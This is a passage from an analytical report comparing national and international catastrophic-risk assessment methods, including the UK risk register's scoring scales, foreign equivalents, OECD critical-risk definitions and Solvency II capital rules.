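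Planners also have the assessment's scenarios and estimates to work with, as well as the matrix. In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the UK's method. According to the resulting report, *Building resilience*, the scenarios and estimates are used to write response plans by departments and by local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers in each area. For example, the register's estimate of 1.34 million patients in a pandemic is more useful for planning hospital capacity than a 9 on the matrix.

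The reply is less convincing when the size of an emergency changes the kind of response it needs. If 1,500 people died in one city, the council could ask neighbouring areas for mortuary space and staff. If 840,000 people died across the country, every area would need help at once and none would have any to spare. A plan for the first emergency could fail completely in the second, even though both involve mass deaths.

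The matrix also does not help a minister decide how to divide a budget. Suppose that £100 million could halve the likelihood of either a catastrophic water failure or a pandemic. The two risks look the same on the matrix, but the minister should almost certainly spend the money on reducing the pandemic risk, given the register's own estimate of deaths.

So a sixth band would be useful, perhaps starting at 25,000 or 100,000 deaths. It would be easy to add, and the existing scores from 1 to 4 could stay as they are. Even if it contained only the pandemic, that would help readers compare the register's entries. Publishing all seven scores for each risk, with an estimate of deaths where one exists, would be even better, because readers could then see how bad an event would be and in what way. For health risks, some further detail is already available in the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*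 (2026), which the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) wrote to complement the register.

Adding another band to the impact scale would not account for several emergencies happening at once. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that UK resilience plans mostly address single crises, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than crises that coincide or trigger each other. This is also a problem for the planners' reply, because plans built around common consequences should cope well with combined crises, whatever their causes. If the committee is right, the UK's plans are more tied to individual scenarios than the official method suggests.

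### Scales in other countries

Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland also score national risks on several kinds of harm, but the highest band for deaths starts at very different points:

| Country and edition | Top band for deaths | Deaths per million residents at that point |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 | Over 1,000 | About 15 |
| Norway, 2019 | Over 300 | About 55 |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Over 10,000 | About 560 |
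| Switzerland, 2020 | Over 10,000 | About 1,100 |

Norway has the lowest threshold for the top band of deaths in absolute terms, but the UK has the lowest relative to its population. A Swiss disaster has to kill about 75 times as large a share of the population as a British one to reach the top band. Higher thresholds leave more room to tell large disasters apart, but all disasters above the top threshold still get the same score for deaths. A pandemic that killed the same share of people as the UK scenario would kill more than 200,000 people in the Netherlands, where the top band begins at 10,000 deaths.

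The countries also differ in what they count. Norwegian analysts assess harm to life and health, nature and culture, the economy, social stability, and democratic values and the capacity to govern. Dutch analysts use six national interests, including social and political stability and the international legal order. The UK has no separate dimension for democracy, although officials added interference in democratic processes to the register in 2026. If a foreign campaign discredited an election without hurting anyone, Norwegian analysts could count it as harm to democratic values, while British assessors would have to record the harm under other headings, such as behaviour or security.

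Switzerland has the most useful method for very large disasters. Its civil protection office measures twelve kinds of damage, from deaths to lost confidence in the state, converts them all into Swiss francs, and plots the total on a logarithmic scale. An event that does a hundred times as much damage as another therefore appears much further along the chart, even if both are catastrophic.

The disadvantage of the Swiss approach is that someone has to put a price on a death, a damaged ecosystem and a loss of public trust. Many people find this distasteful, and the prices are open to dispute. But any method that combines different harms into one figure has to weigh them against each other, and doing so explicitly seems better than leaving the weights in an unpublished formula. The 2020 edition ranked a long electricity shortage as the greatest risk, ahead of an influenza pandemic. A reader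 who disagrees with that ranking can examine and dispute the prices behind it.

### The United States

American officials have assessed national risks several times, but not with one overall impact score like the UK's. The Department of Homeland Security's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment covered 23 types of event and measured six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement, psychological distress, and environmental damage.

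The thresholds in that assessment set the minimum for including an event. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire had to cause more than $100 million in direct losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than a thousand times that much damage. A dam failure had to kill at least one person. A cyberattack on data had to cause $1 billion in losses, while one with physical effects had to cause either one death or $100 million in losses. The pandemic in the assessment was a severe influenza outbreak that made a quarter of the population ill. These low thresholds make sense for deciding what to study, but an event that passes one is not necessarily a national catastrophe.

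FEMA's 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment sets national targets, including one for shelter, in practical units such as people or beds. These targets can be as large as necessary, so they avoid the ceiling of a fixed scoring scale. But the method has no common unit for comparing a shortage of shelter with a shortage of hospital staff, so it does not show which disaster would be worst overall.

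FEMA also runs the National Risk Index, an online tool that rates counties and smaller areas. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (September 2026) describes it as the only national index that combines disaster losses with a community's social vulnerability and resilience. GAO also found that FEMA has no established way to collect regular feedback from users, and so cannot tell how well the tool meets their needs.

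The index is not much use for judging national catastrophes. It covers only natural hazards such as floods and tornadoes, and leaves out pandemics and attacks. It also starts from expected annual loss, which spreads the cost of rare disasters over many years. A hazard that causes $10 million of damage every year has the same expected annual loss as one that causes $10 billion once in a thousand years, even though a county that could pay for the first out of its ordinary budget might be destroyed by the second.

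In a March 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a new National Resilience Strategy and ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register. The national security adviser had 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to coordinate the register, which would identify and quantify natural and malicious risks to national infrastructure and the people who use it. It is unclear whether officials have finished the register.

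The order gives this register a more ambitious purpose than the British one. Its figures are supposed to inform federal budget priorities, state and private investment, and the work of intelligence agencies. States and companies can use the figures only if officials share them, which may be difficult if the estimates draw on secret intelligence. The British defence of a five-point scale is that planners prepare for common consequences whatever the score. That defence would not work for a register meant to guide spending, because someone dividing a budget needs to know whether a disaster would cost $20 billion or $2 trillion.

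## How registers choose the scenario, the likelihood band and the time horizon

In the UK register, each impact score describes a single imagined event. The impact score for river flooding, for example, is for one particular flood, and the likelihood score beside it is the chance of that flood. Both scores therefore depend heavily on which flood officials choose.

### From a hazard to a scenario

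The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) is responsible for environmental risks, so it must describe and score river flooding and lead the planning for it. Officials first decide whether a risk is serious enough to assess. An internal guide to the method from about 2019, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), set a minimum likelihood for natural hazards and accidents, generally a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, officials looked for credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. Risks that didn't meet these tests went on a list for later review, as did risks whose effects resembled those of a more likely one.

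Defra then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario. It has to be challenging but plausible, and supported by data, intelligence or past events. Officials discard variations they think highly unlikely. The UK's 2026 scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area, which loses services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

After outside experts challenge the department's work, the government's chief scientific adviser and ministers approve the finished assessment. The common format is meant to stop one department from submitting its best case while another submits its worst.

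But there is no formula for "reasonable". The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a committee on risk planning, describes the scenario as a subjective judgement somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst one. That range is wide enough to include scenarios with different scores. Suppose Defra's models gave a 4% chance over five years to a flood that kills 150 people, and a 0.8% chance to one that kills 600. On the register's scales, the first flood would score 3 for likelihood and 3 for deaths, while the second would score 2 and 4. Both pairs would be correct, but a reader who saw only one would not know about the other.

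Officials sometimes publish more than one scenario for a risk. The Cabinet Office says they do this when the scenarios would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning, as with coastal, river and surface water flooding. These scenarios describe different kinds of flood, not milder and more severe versions of the same one.

### Five bands and two horizons

Defra next estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once in five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, the period is two years. The percentage falls into one of five bands, and each boundary between bands is five times the one below it. The top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely.

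The table converts the bands into approximate return periods, using the formula for repeated years and assuming a constant annual probability.

| Score | Chance within the period | Non-malicious risk (five years) | Malicious risk (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Rarer than once in 2,500 years | Rarer than once in 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Once in 500 to 2,500 years | Once in 200 to 1,000 years |
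| 3 | 1–5% | Once in 100 to 500 years | Once in 40 to 200 years |
| 4 | 5–25% | Once in 18 to 100 years | Once in 7 to 40 years |
| 5 | Over 25% | More often than once in 18 years | More often than once in 7 years |

Floods and attacks appear on the same matrix, but an attack with a score of 3 is about two and a half times as likely in any one year as a flood at the same point in the band. Readers have to convert the scores before comparing how likely the two events are next year.

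To estimate how likely an attack is, assessors judge intent, capability and vulnerability, then convert that judgement using a scale from the intelligence profession that matches phrases about likelihood to percentages. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that using different methods for attacks and hazards could skew planning and funding.

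The committee also found that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for malicious risks. That range is wider than any of the three middle bands. If the true chance of an attack is between 0.7% and 7%, its score could be 2, 3 or 4.

The time periods have changed as well. The 2020 register's matrix, reproduced in the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the method, used the same percentage bands but applied them to a single year. A 1-in-1,000-year flood had a 0.1% chance on that scale and scored 1. Its chance over five years is about 0.5%, so it now scores 2, even if the annual risk is the same. The change helped distinguish between rare events, because the lowest band used to cover everything rarer than once in 500 years.

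### How the scale treats a supereruption

The first US assessment of global catastrophic risk put the chance of a supereruption at about 6.7 in 100,000 a year. If a British department had to score one, it would calculate the chance over five years like this:

1 − (1 − 0.000067)^5 ≈ 0.00034, or about 0.03%

This is about a sixth of the lowest band's upper limit. Over thirty years, the period in the US law, the chance is about 0.2%, on the border between scores of 1 and 2.

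A supereruption would have passed the older test for inclusion, because its annual chance is above 1 in 100,000. An asteroid 3 kilometres wide, which hits the Earth about once in 10 million years, would have failed by a factor of a hundred. (The guide also gives its minimum as 0.00001%, apparently by mistake for 0.001%. Anyone who took the smaller figure literally could have let the asteroid in.)

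The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so a 1-in-3,000-year event and a 1-in-90,000-year event both score 1, although the first is thirty times as likely. The highest impact band has no upper limit, so the matrix cell for very unlikely catastrophes holds the widest range of risks, and differences in size matter most for those risks.

Two events in that cell can have very different expected death tolls. Suppose the first has a 0.19% chance of happening in five years and would kill 1,500 people in the UK, so the expected number of deaths is about 3. The second is a supereruption, assumed here to ruin enough harvests to kill 1% of the population, or about 670,000 people. Its expected death toll over the same period is about 220, more than seventy times as large. Yet both events score 1 for likelihood and could score 5 for impact.

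Drawing on twelve interviews with civil servants, Hilton told the Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that reasonable worst-case scenarios and capped five-point scales understate high-impact risks. The arithmetic supports him, and adding bands at the bottom of the scale would help more than lengthening the assessment period. A longer period would not be enough by itself, because a supereruption has only about a 0.1% chance of happening in fifteen years and would still score 1 for likelihood.

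### Acute and chronic risks

A problem like antimicrobial resistance is harder than a flood to describe as a scenario with a start and an end. Under the older method, departments therefore described a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. The guide's examples of chronic risks included modern slavery and child sexual abuse.

Under this approach, the 2020 register put antimicrobial resistance at the middle impact level, for which the example death toll was about 41 to 200. That is far below the government's later estimate of 7,600 UK deaths a year. Officials were probably scoring an increase in the problem rather than all of it.

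The Academy recommended a separate but linked process for chronic risks, and officials removed them from the main assessment in 2022. The public register followed in 2023. The UK Government published a replacement, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It groups chronic risks under seven themes, including technology, biosecurity and the environment.

The split removed antimicrobial resistance from the matrix, although its score there was misleading anyway. Climate change and AI had no entries of their own on the 2020 matrix, so they lost no score. The 2023 register had only a short description of all three in its pages on method, along with a promise of a new process.

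Climate change still affects the scores through floods, heatwaves and other weather, but a five-year period includes little of the trend. About 6.3 million properties in England are now at risk of flooding, and the Environment Agency thinks this could rise to 8 million by 2050. Nearly all of that rise would come after the five years Defra has to consider when it scores a flood.

AI is harder to classify. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, pointed out that the 2023 register had no AI risk among its acute risks, although AI could make accidents and cyberattacks worse. The government still lists AI as chronic in 2026 and says it monitors how AI changes the other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and cheaper to launch. This approach works better for gradual effects, such as job losses, than for a sudden accident caused mainly by an AI system, which would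 fit the government's own definition of an acute risk.

Separating chronic from acute risks was still an improvement. The old method forced slow problems into a format that made them look small, and departments must now show, at every update, how chronic risks affect acute ones. But ministers can no longer see both kinds on one scale, so it is harder to ask whether the country spends too much on sudden emergencies and too little on steady harm.

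### What the Lords and the Academy recommended

When the Lords committee reported in December 2021, officials considered a risk for the assessment only if it could plausibly happen in the next two years. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, defended the short period, saying that forecasts become more uncertain further into the future. But Vallance told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

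Hargreaves's concern that longer forecasts are less certain is reasonable for war or terrorism, but not for rare natural hazards. The annual chance of a supereruption is the same in year fifteen as in year one, so forecasting it over a longer period is no less certain. The time horizon does affect whether the chance looks large enough to act on.

The committee concluded that the two-year period made officials underestimate both unlikely and chronic risks, and that the matrix could create false confidence. It recommended:

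- a five-year period for the assessment, with a fresh look at every risk each year
- an additional fifteen-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks, the most significant risks and those whose timing is unpredictable
- several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and some scenarios in which one failure causes others
- a second matrix that plots impact against the country's vulnerability

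Three current or former chief scientific advisers said that multiple scenarios were needed. One of them, Sir John Beddington, spoke of "enormous variation" between the most probable form of a risk, the reasonable worst case and the very worst case.

The committee also complained that the assessment, with about 130 risks, was too long to be useful. This is hard to reconcile with its request for more scenarios and a second matrix. It proposed organising the document around the consequences that many emergencies share, and adding a short list of risks that have very high consequences or need specialised plans. That would save space only if officials dropped many of the individual entries.

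The Academy agreed about using multiple scenarios and went further on likelihood, arguing that it should not be the main way to set priorities, because nobody can estimate it with much confidence for every risk. It also questioned the assumption that a plan for the worst case will cover milder versions. For example, a plan to evacuate a whole city may be little help to a council that needs to shelter the residents of two streets.

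More radically, the Academy proposed a matrix that plots impact against preparedness, and tried it on a flood scenario with participants from Defra and the Environment Agency. Officials would assess how ready the country is for any risk with a "non-zero likelihood", and give priority to harmful events for which it is badly prepared. The results would change as the government built flood defences or stockpiles, so ministers could see whether their spending had worked.

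Almost every scenario has a non-zero likelihood, so a government that ignored likelihood could spend as much on a 1-in-a-million-year event as on a 1-in-100-year one. The Academy kept likelihood as a secondary consideration, mainly for frequent events with good records. That seems right for terrorism, where estimates of likelihood are weak. It is less convincing for supereruptions and asteroid impacts, which are rare but have better estimates than many attacks do.

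### What the government has changed

In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK Government welcomed the committee's recommendations on risk assessment and considered them together with the Academy's. The 2022 assessment adopted the five-year period for non-malicious risks but kept two years for malicious ones. The Academy says officials implemented many of its recommendations in that assessment.

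The government did not introduce the fifteen-year assessment. Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, asked in a January 2023 debate why the government would not commit to looking more than five years ahead (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The Chronic Risks Analysis has since partly met that request by covering medium-term and long-term dangers. But a supereruption does not belong there because it is sudden, and it is too unlikely to stand out in the main assessment.

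Officials have also replaced the old two-year cycle with continuous updates. They published new versions of the register in January 2025 (UK Government, *Module 1 Implementation Update*, 2025) and July 2026. Continuous updates are useful for cyberattacks, which can change within months, but matter much less for earthquakes. But departments may put off difficult work without a fixed deadline, and Gideon Henderson, then Defra's chief scientific adviser, had warned the Lords committee that continuous assessment needs a regular one to force action.

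The government has been slower to adopt the Lords committee's recommendation to use several scenarios for each risk. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, says that officials are reviewing the method and considering this change. They will start applying the lessons in 2027, six years after the committee's recommendation.

The government has also adopted something like the Academy's preparedness scale, though only for internal use. Its National Capabilities Assessment examines 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies, and in 2026 a dedicated team challenged the findings for the first time. The assessment tests those capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it would not reveal that a capability able to cope with such a scenario would fail in a worse one.

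### Whether to plan for the extremes

The Cabinet Office discards highly unlikely variations so that planners can prepare in proportion to the risk. Almost every hazard has some version that would overwhelm any possible plan. A local official can work out how many boats and beds to arrange for a two-week flood in one city, but could not arrange enough for a flood that covered half of England. Money is also limited, and spending it on an event that will probably never happen leaves less for floods that happen every decade.

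Extreme scenarios are also mostly guesswork. Planners know roughly what a flooded city looks like, but nobody knows how British shops, hospitals and police would cope with two years of failed harvests. Detailed plans for such an event could easily be wrong.

The case against the cut-off is that much of the expected harm may come from the versions it removes. The biosecurity researcher Piers Millett told the Lords committee that some very rare risks have such large impacts that "we cannot afford to set them aside". Consider an invented hazard that comes in three versions:

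| Version | Chance in five years | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Very severe | 0.4% | 20,000 | 80 |
| Extreme | 0.04% | 500,000 | 200 |

Officials who discarded the extreme version as highly unlikely would leave more than 60% of the expected deaths out of their assessment. They would probably plan for the very severe version, which accounts for a quarter of the expected deaths.

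The result depends on how fast deaths rise as likelihood falls. In the table, each version is a tenth as likely as the one above it but at least twenty times as deadly. If each were only three times as deadly, the extreme version would account for about 6% of the expected deaths, and officials could leave it out without changing the total much.

Suppose the chance of an event with more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means that very large events are relatively more common. If α is below 1, deaths rise faster than likelihood falls, and most of the expected loss comes from the largest events. If α is above 1, each larger and rarer group of events adds less to the expected loss than the one before.

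The death toll from a river flood probably has a natural limit, because the flood can drown only people near the river. An infectious disease can keep spreading, so the worst outbreaks may well account for most of the loss. For the rarest hazards, there are too few past events to measure α, so critics cannot prove that most of the loss comes from the extremes. But leaving the extremes out is also a guess, because it treats their share of the loss as zero.

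Ministers cannot set a budget from expected deaths alone, because money does more good against some dangers than others. Nobody can stop a supereruption, for instance, but a government could store food or plan how to ration it. Ministers also need to compare how many lives another million pounds would save against each danger, which they cannot do for an event that nobody has assessed.

Proportionate planning is therefore a good reason to leave extreme scenarios out of a local flood plan, but not out of the assessment that ministers see. Officials could keep the reasonable worst case for every risk and add a more extreme scenario for the few hazards that could kill a large share of the population. The review due to take effect from 2027 is an opportunity to do this, provided some of the extra scenarios are worse than the present ones.

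## The OECD's global shocks and critical risks

British assessors score a disaster mainly by its effects on Britain. In 2011 the OECD tried a test based on how far a disaster would spread across the world, but in its 2014 advice to member governments it returned to a national test.

### Shocks that cross continents

The OECD's 2011 report, *Future Global Shocks*, defines a global shock as "a rapid onset event with severely disruptive consequences covering at least two continents" (quoted in Marien's review, *OECD, Future Global Shocks*). The OECD thought many disasters were bad enough to need foreign aid, but few had knock-on effects on several continents.

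Requiring a shock to affect more than one continent gives odd results in borderline cases. A large earthquake in Istanbul could affect both Europe and Asia without causing harm outside the city. A famine confined to Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, would not meet the requirement, though in practice it would probably disrupt enough trade elsewhere to qualify.

The definition does not quantify "severely disruptive", but the phrase sets a much lower threshold than the US statute does. The 2008 financial crisis was clearly a global shock, but it did not set back human civilization. An OECD interviewee told a University of Oxford project that it is now difficult to find any shocks that are not global, because economies are so interconnected. If that is right, the continental test excludes very little, and whether a shock qualifies depends almost entirely on what counts as severe.

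The OECD published five case studies, on pandemics, financial crises, cyber risks, geomagnetic storms and social unrest. Geomagnetic storms, which begin with eruptions on the Sun, fit the definition best. The most severe one on record disrupted telegraph networks worldwide in 1859, and some estimates put the damage from a similar storm today at several trillion dollars.

Cyber risks fitted the idea of a global shock less well. In *Reducing systemic cybersecurity risk*, Ian Brown and Peter Sommer concluded that very few single cyber events could cause one (Brown, 2011). The OECD thought two events at once, or a cyberattack during another disaster, more likely to do so. The judgement about single events has looked dated since July 2024, when one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and grounded flights on several continents within hours.

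The OECD's *Social Unrest* treated unrest largely as a result of the other shocks and examined how a pandemic, a cyber failure or a financial crisis could lead to it.

Marien complained that the OECD had neglected huge volcanic eruptions, nuclear detonations and a rapid release of methane into the atmosphere. The definition would cover all three if they did enough damage, but the OECD did not choose them as cases. The definition does exclude slow changes such as rising seas and the spread of antibiotic resistance, even though they could harm every continent, because it requires a rapid onset.

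A practical argument for this limit is that the OECD's advice on emergencies was mostly about early warning, reserves and getting supplies to people quickly, which help much more in a sudden disaster than in a decline that lasts fifty years. But the distinction between slow and sudden is unclear, since a housing bubble can grow for a decade and then bring down banks in a week. In the year the OECD published its report, the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) brought together scientists and policymakers to discuss slow-developing catastrophic risks, which may build up gradually and end in an abrupt shift.

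### What makes a risk "critical"

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014) defines critical risks as threats and hazards that pose "the most strategically significant risk" because of their likelihood and "the national significance of their disruptive consequences". Its preamble mentions *Future Global Shocks*, but the Recommendation does not use that report's definition.

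The word "most" makes this a ranking. Even a very safe country has some risks that are more significant than the rest, so every government can draw up a list. A risk can also become critical without growing, if a government reduces the risks ranked above it.

The OECD's definition also joins likelihood and consequences with "and", so a government could reasonably leave out a terrible event because it is too unlikely. US law, by contrast, sets no minimum probability for a global catastrophic risk. The OECD's wording fits poorly with its own preamble, where it praises the 2011 report for its attention to "unlikely or unforeseeable" events. In a separate part of the text, the OECD does ask governments to prepare for unexpected crises through flexible resources and shared expertise.

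The OECD did not define "national significance", and its examples show that the threshold can be low. *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, the OECD's latest review of how countries have applied the Recommendation, includes a table of critical risks that occurred between about 2016 and 2023. The table lists both the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, which killed 48,448 people, and a 2017 rockslide in Switzerland, which killed eight hikers and forced 147 people to leave their homes. Eight deaths would score 1 on the UK's scale for deaths.

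The definition then divides critical risks by speed:

- **Sudden onset**, such as earthquakes, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks.
- **Gradual onset**, such as pandemics.
- **Steady state**, notably risks from illicit trade and organised crime.

The OECD used pandemics as a case study of rapid onset in 2011, but in 2014 they were its only example of gradual onset. Both labels are defensible, because a new virus takes weeks or months to spread, which is slow compared with an earthquake and fast compared with rising seas. Still, "gradual" could mislead a health minister into expecting time to deliberate. In March 2020, COVID-19 cases in many countries were doubling every few days.

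Organised crime fits poorly into a definition that depends on likelihood, because it is certain to continue next year. Officials can usefully estimate only how much harm it does and whether that harm is growing. The OECD included it partly so that governments would map illicit activity and compare its danger with that of natural hazards. British ministers lost this kind of comparison when officials moved chronic risks out of the main assessment. The OECD's approach is better in this respect, although it left each country to work out how to measure a smuggling network and a flood on the same scale.

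### Who pays for a danger to everyone

The move to a national test makes sense because the OECD was writing for governments, each of which has power and money only within its own borders.

A national test can still identify a worldwide danger, because a worldwide famine is also a famine in each country. If every government ranked risks by the expected harm to its own people, a supereruption could rank high on every list. But each government may still have too little reason to pay for protection. Suppose a new warning system would cost $3 billion and reduce expected losses by $200 million in each of 40 countries. Together they would avoid $8 billion in expected losses, but any country that bought the system alone would spend $2.8 billion more than it could expect to save. All 40 could therefore list the danger as critical and still wait for another country to act.

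Sometimes one country pays anyway. American taxpayers fund most of NASA's asteroid search, which protects people everywhere. A rich country with a space agency can do this more easily than a small country can.

A national test also gives little weight to harm that a country causes abroad. If a laboratory accident would mostly kill people in neighbouring states, the government responsible for the laboratory could give the risk a lower priority than those states would want.

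The OECD's Recommendation calls for a "transboundary" approach, with shared early-warning systems and joint training with other countries. But its definition of "transboundary" also covers effects that spread from one economic sector or community to another, so a government could study how a power cut affects its own hospitals and call the work transboundary. In its latest review, the OECD found that international cooperation was still among the least developed and least practised parts of crisis management. Governments find joint planning difficult for many other reasons, such as secrecy, so the definition may not be the cause.

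### What the surveys found

The OECD surveyed 34 countries in 2016 for its first progress report, according to Marsh McLennan's *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risk*. Marsh McLennan, an insurance and consulting firm that worked on the project, said many countries had adopted national strategies but progress was uneven. The OECD's report, which went to its Council in 2018, found strong results on three of the Recommendation's five principles. It found gaps in reducing disaster risk, especially for critical infrastructure, and in learning from past crises.

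The report concluded that, with a few exceptions, countries could stop disasters from disrupting social order for long or spreading to the whole economy. Two years after the report reached the Council, COVID-19 caused long social disruption and economy-wide damage almost everywhere. By early 2023, OECD countries had officially recorded more than 3.26 million deaths from it, which is probably an undercount.

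By the second review, 41 countries had signed up to the Recommendation (the OECD's 38 members plus Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia). The OECD again based its findings on a survey of 34 countries. Many more countries now had a national risk assessment, and publishing a risk register, rare in 2016, had become common. Nearly all respondents said the Recommendation had influenced their national strategies in some way. Germany, for example, cites it in its disaster resilience strategy.

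But the OECD also found that eight practices had become slightly less common since 2016:

- consulting a variety of stakeholders when making policy
- using local risk assessments to anticipate risks
- supporting public research on specific emerging risks
- researching and modelling the links between critical risks
- teaching risk awareness through public education
- two-way communication with the public before and during a crisis
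- reviewing policy after a disaster
- publishing those reviews

The two declines in research are the most worrying for very large disasters. A local failure becomes a global shock by spreading from one system to another, and governments cannot plan for that without knowing how the systems are connected. The OECD specifically asked for more work on both subjects in its first report. The fall in reviews is also hard to excuse, because countries averaged more disasters per year in 2017–2022 than in 2014–2016.

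These trends are somewhat uncertain. With 34 respondents, a change in one country's answer moves a result by about three percentage points, and the same countries may not have answered both times. Governments also had a reason to be generous because they were rating their own work, so the reported declines are more believable than the reported progress.

The most useful finding may be that governments had trouble turning risk assessments into expensive decisions, such as building stockpiles or paying for spare production capacity, as the pandemic showed. A risk can be listed as "critical" for years without leading to any purchases. Most countries had not worked out the core capabilities they would need in a major disaster, and few reported using cost-benefit analysis to choose investments.

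### Emerging critical risks

In June 2024 the OECD published a supplement, the *Framework on management of emerging critical risks*. An emerging critical risk must meet the 2014 definition and be either new or a familiar risk "evolving due to new or unfamiliar conditions". A new virus that met the definition would count, and so might an old one that spread to a new region because the climate had warmed.

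Keeping the 2014 definition creates a difficulty because it relies on likelihood, which is hardest to estimate for something that has never happened. The OECD describes these risks as transboundary, highly uncertain and systemic, but its formal definition requires none of those features. Governments have used the idea for fairly local dangers. For example, South Korea's exercises on emerging risks have simulated electric vehicle fires and crowd disasters.

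The framework has seven steps. Officials identify emerging risks, assess them and share the results, look for gaps in how the country manages them, and decide which improvements to recommend first. They then test the country's readiness in exercises, write plans that can change with the evidence, and carry out the recommendations with a budget.

For OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, researchers compared four countries with these steps, using documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials. They graded each step on five levels, from "nascent" to "pioneering":

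| Country | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Two national risk assessments, with public consultation | No regular exercises for emerging risks |
| Israel | One assessment that binds all ministries | Turning recommendations into enough money and action |
| South Korea | A dedicated centre that reviews new risks twice a year | Ministries need not act on its follow-up messages |
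| United States | Several agencies with their own methods | No single office for assessing all risks at the Department of Homeland Security |

The researchers found no direct process at the Department of Homeland Security for connecting an emerging risk to budgets or strategy. The department also has to produce the assessments under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

Israel got the best grades, "leading" or higher on most steps, although Hamas's attack in October 2023 surprised its government. The grades measure procedures, and a country with excellent procedures can still misjudge a particular enemy.

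The same publication describes a way to rank new dangers without estimating how likely they are. An OECD expert group on artificial intelligence reviewed about 250 sources and found 36 potential risks. Its members rated each risk for importance and for how much anyone could do about it. After further discussion, they chose ten priorities, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI systems whose objectives do not match human values. This seems more honest than inventing a probability, but the ratings don't allow a comparison between an AI accident and a flood with a known return period.

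The OECD has also moved some way back towards a global view. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* offers a method for finding "global" emerging risks that cross borders, with tools such as patent analysis and crowd forecasting. The OECD's names for this work have varied. In 2023 it held a workshop on AI under an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks" (OECD, 2023). A later OECD report places similar work under an initiative on "Emerging Global Transformations", a name that also covers beneficial changes and does not suggest extinction.

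### The 2026 revision

Between 13 January and 14 February 2026, the OECD (2026) invited public comments on a revised Recommendation. It wanted the revision to take account of COVID-19, more extreme weather, fragile supply chains, digital technologies and "hybrid threats", which usually means hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation.

The revision keeps five main parts, but the OECD's outline of the draft shows some changes of emphasis:

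| 2014 text | 2026 draft, in outline |
|---|---|
| An all-hazards and transboundary approach | An all-hazards and whole-of-society approach |
| Foresight, risk assessment and plans to finance losses | Risk assessment that informs decisions on closing gaps |
| Public awareness and investment in prevention | Prevention, infrastructure that keeps working, and secure supplies of essential goods |
| Adaptable crisis management | Capacity to manage unanticipated national crises |
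| Transparency, accountability and learning | Transparency, accountability and learning |

The draft's clearest addition is secure supplies, which is sensible after countries competed for masks in 2020 and gas in 2022. Under the draft, the OECD would also ask governments to hold officials accountable when they fail to carry out their responsibilities. In the OECD's latest review, most countries had no public body to do this, and those that did generally gave it power only to advise or warn.

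It is less clear that a stronger link between risk assessment and decisions will change much. In the 2014 text, the OECD already asked governments to connect the two directly, and many did not.

The first heading no longer includes "transboundary", and the fourth refers to "national" crises. The full text may still cover cooperation between countries in detail, but nothing in the outline suggests that the OECD plans to make worldwide dangers a separate category. The consultation's short description of critical risks mentions only their "strategically significant consequences for societies and economies", and omits likelihood and national significance. This is probably just shorthand, since the phrase describes the existing Recommendation. But if the final definition followed that wording, a government could no longer leave out a catastrophe just because it was improbable.

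The OECD's Public Governance Committee must approve the draft before the Council can adopt it. There is no public sign that the Council has adopted it. The 2014 definition remains in force until the Council adopts a revision.

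## One-in-200-year losses and "severe but plausible" tests in finance

The OECD leaves each government to judge how likely and how harmful a critical risk has to be. European insurance regulators set the likelihood themselves, requiring an insurer to be able to survive a loss with a 1-in-200 chance of happening in the next year. The insurer's analysts must work out how large that loss is. Bank supervisors also use a looser standard, under which a bank imagines a "severe but plausible" crisis and estimates what it would lose.

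### Capital for a very bad year

The 1-in-200 rule comes from the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as Solvency II, which has applied since 2016. An insurer's "own funds" are roughly its assets minus what it owes, mostly to policyholders. Its capital requirement is the value at risk of those funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. If L is the loss over the year, the value at risk is the smallest amount x for which

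P(L > x) ≤ 0.5%

Suppose an insurer has assets of €1.1 billion and owes €1 billion, so its own funds are €100 million. If its analysts find a 0.5% chance of losing more than €80 million over the year, it must hold €80 million and has €20 million to spare.

The calculation must cover "all quantifiable risks", including those from policies the insurer expects to sell in the next 12 months. It includes unexpectedly high claims, falling markets, defaults and operational failures, but leaves out bad strategic decisions and damage to reputation, which are hard to quantify even though they have ruined many firms.

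An insurer that falls below the requirement can keep trading while it rebuilds its capital. The European Union also set a lower minimum, below which an insurer loses its licence unless it recovers quickly.

### Where the figure came from

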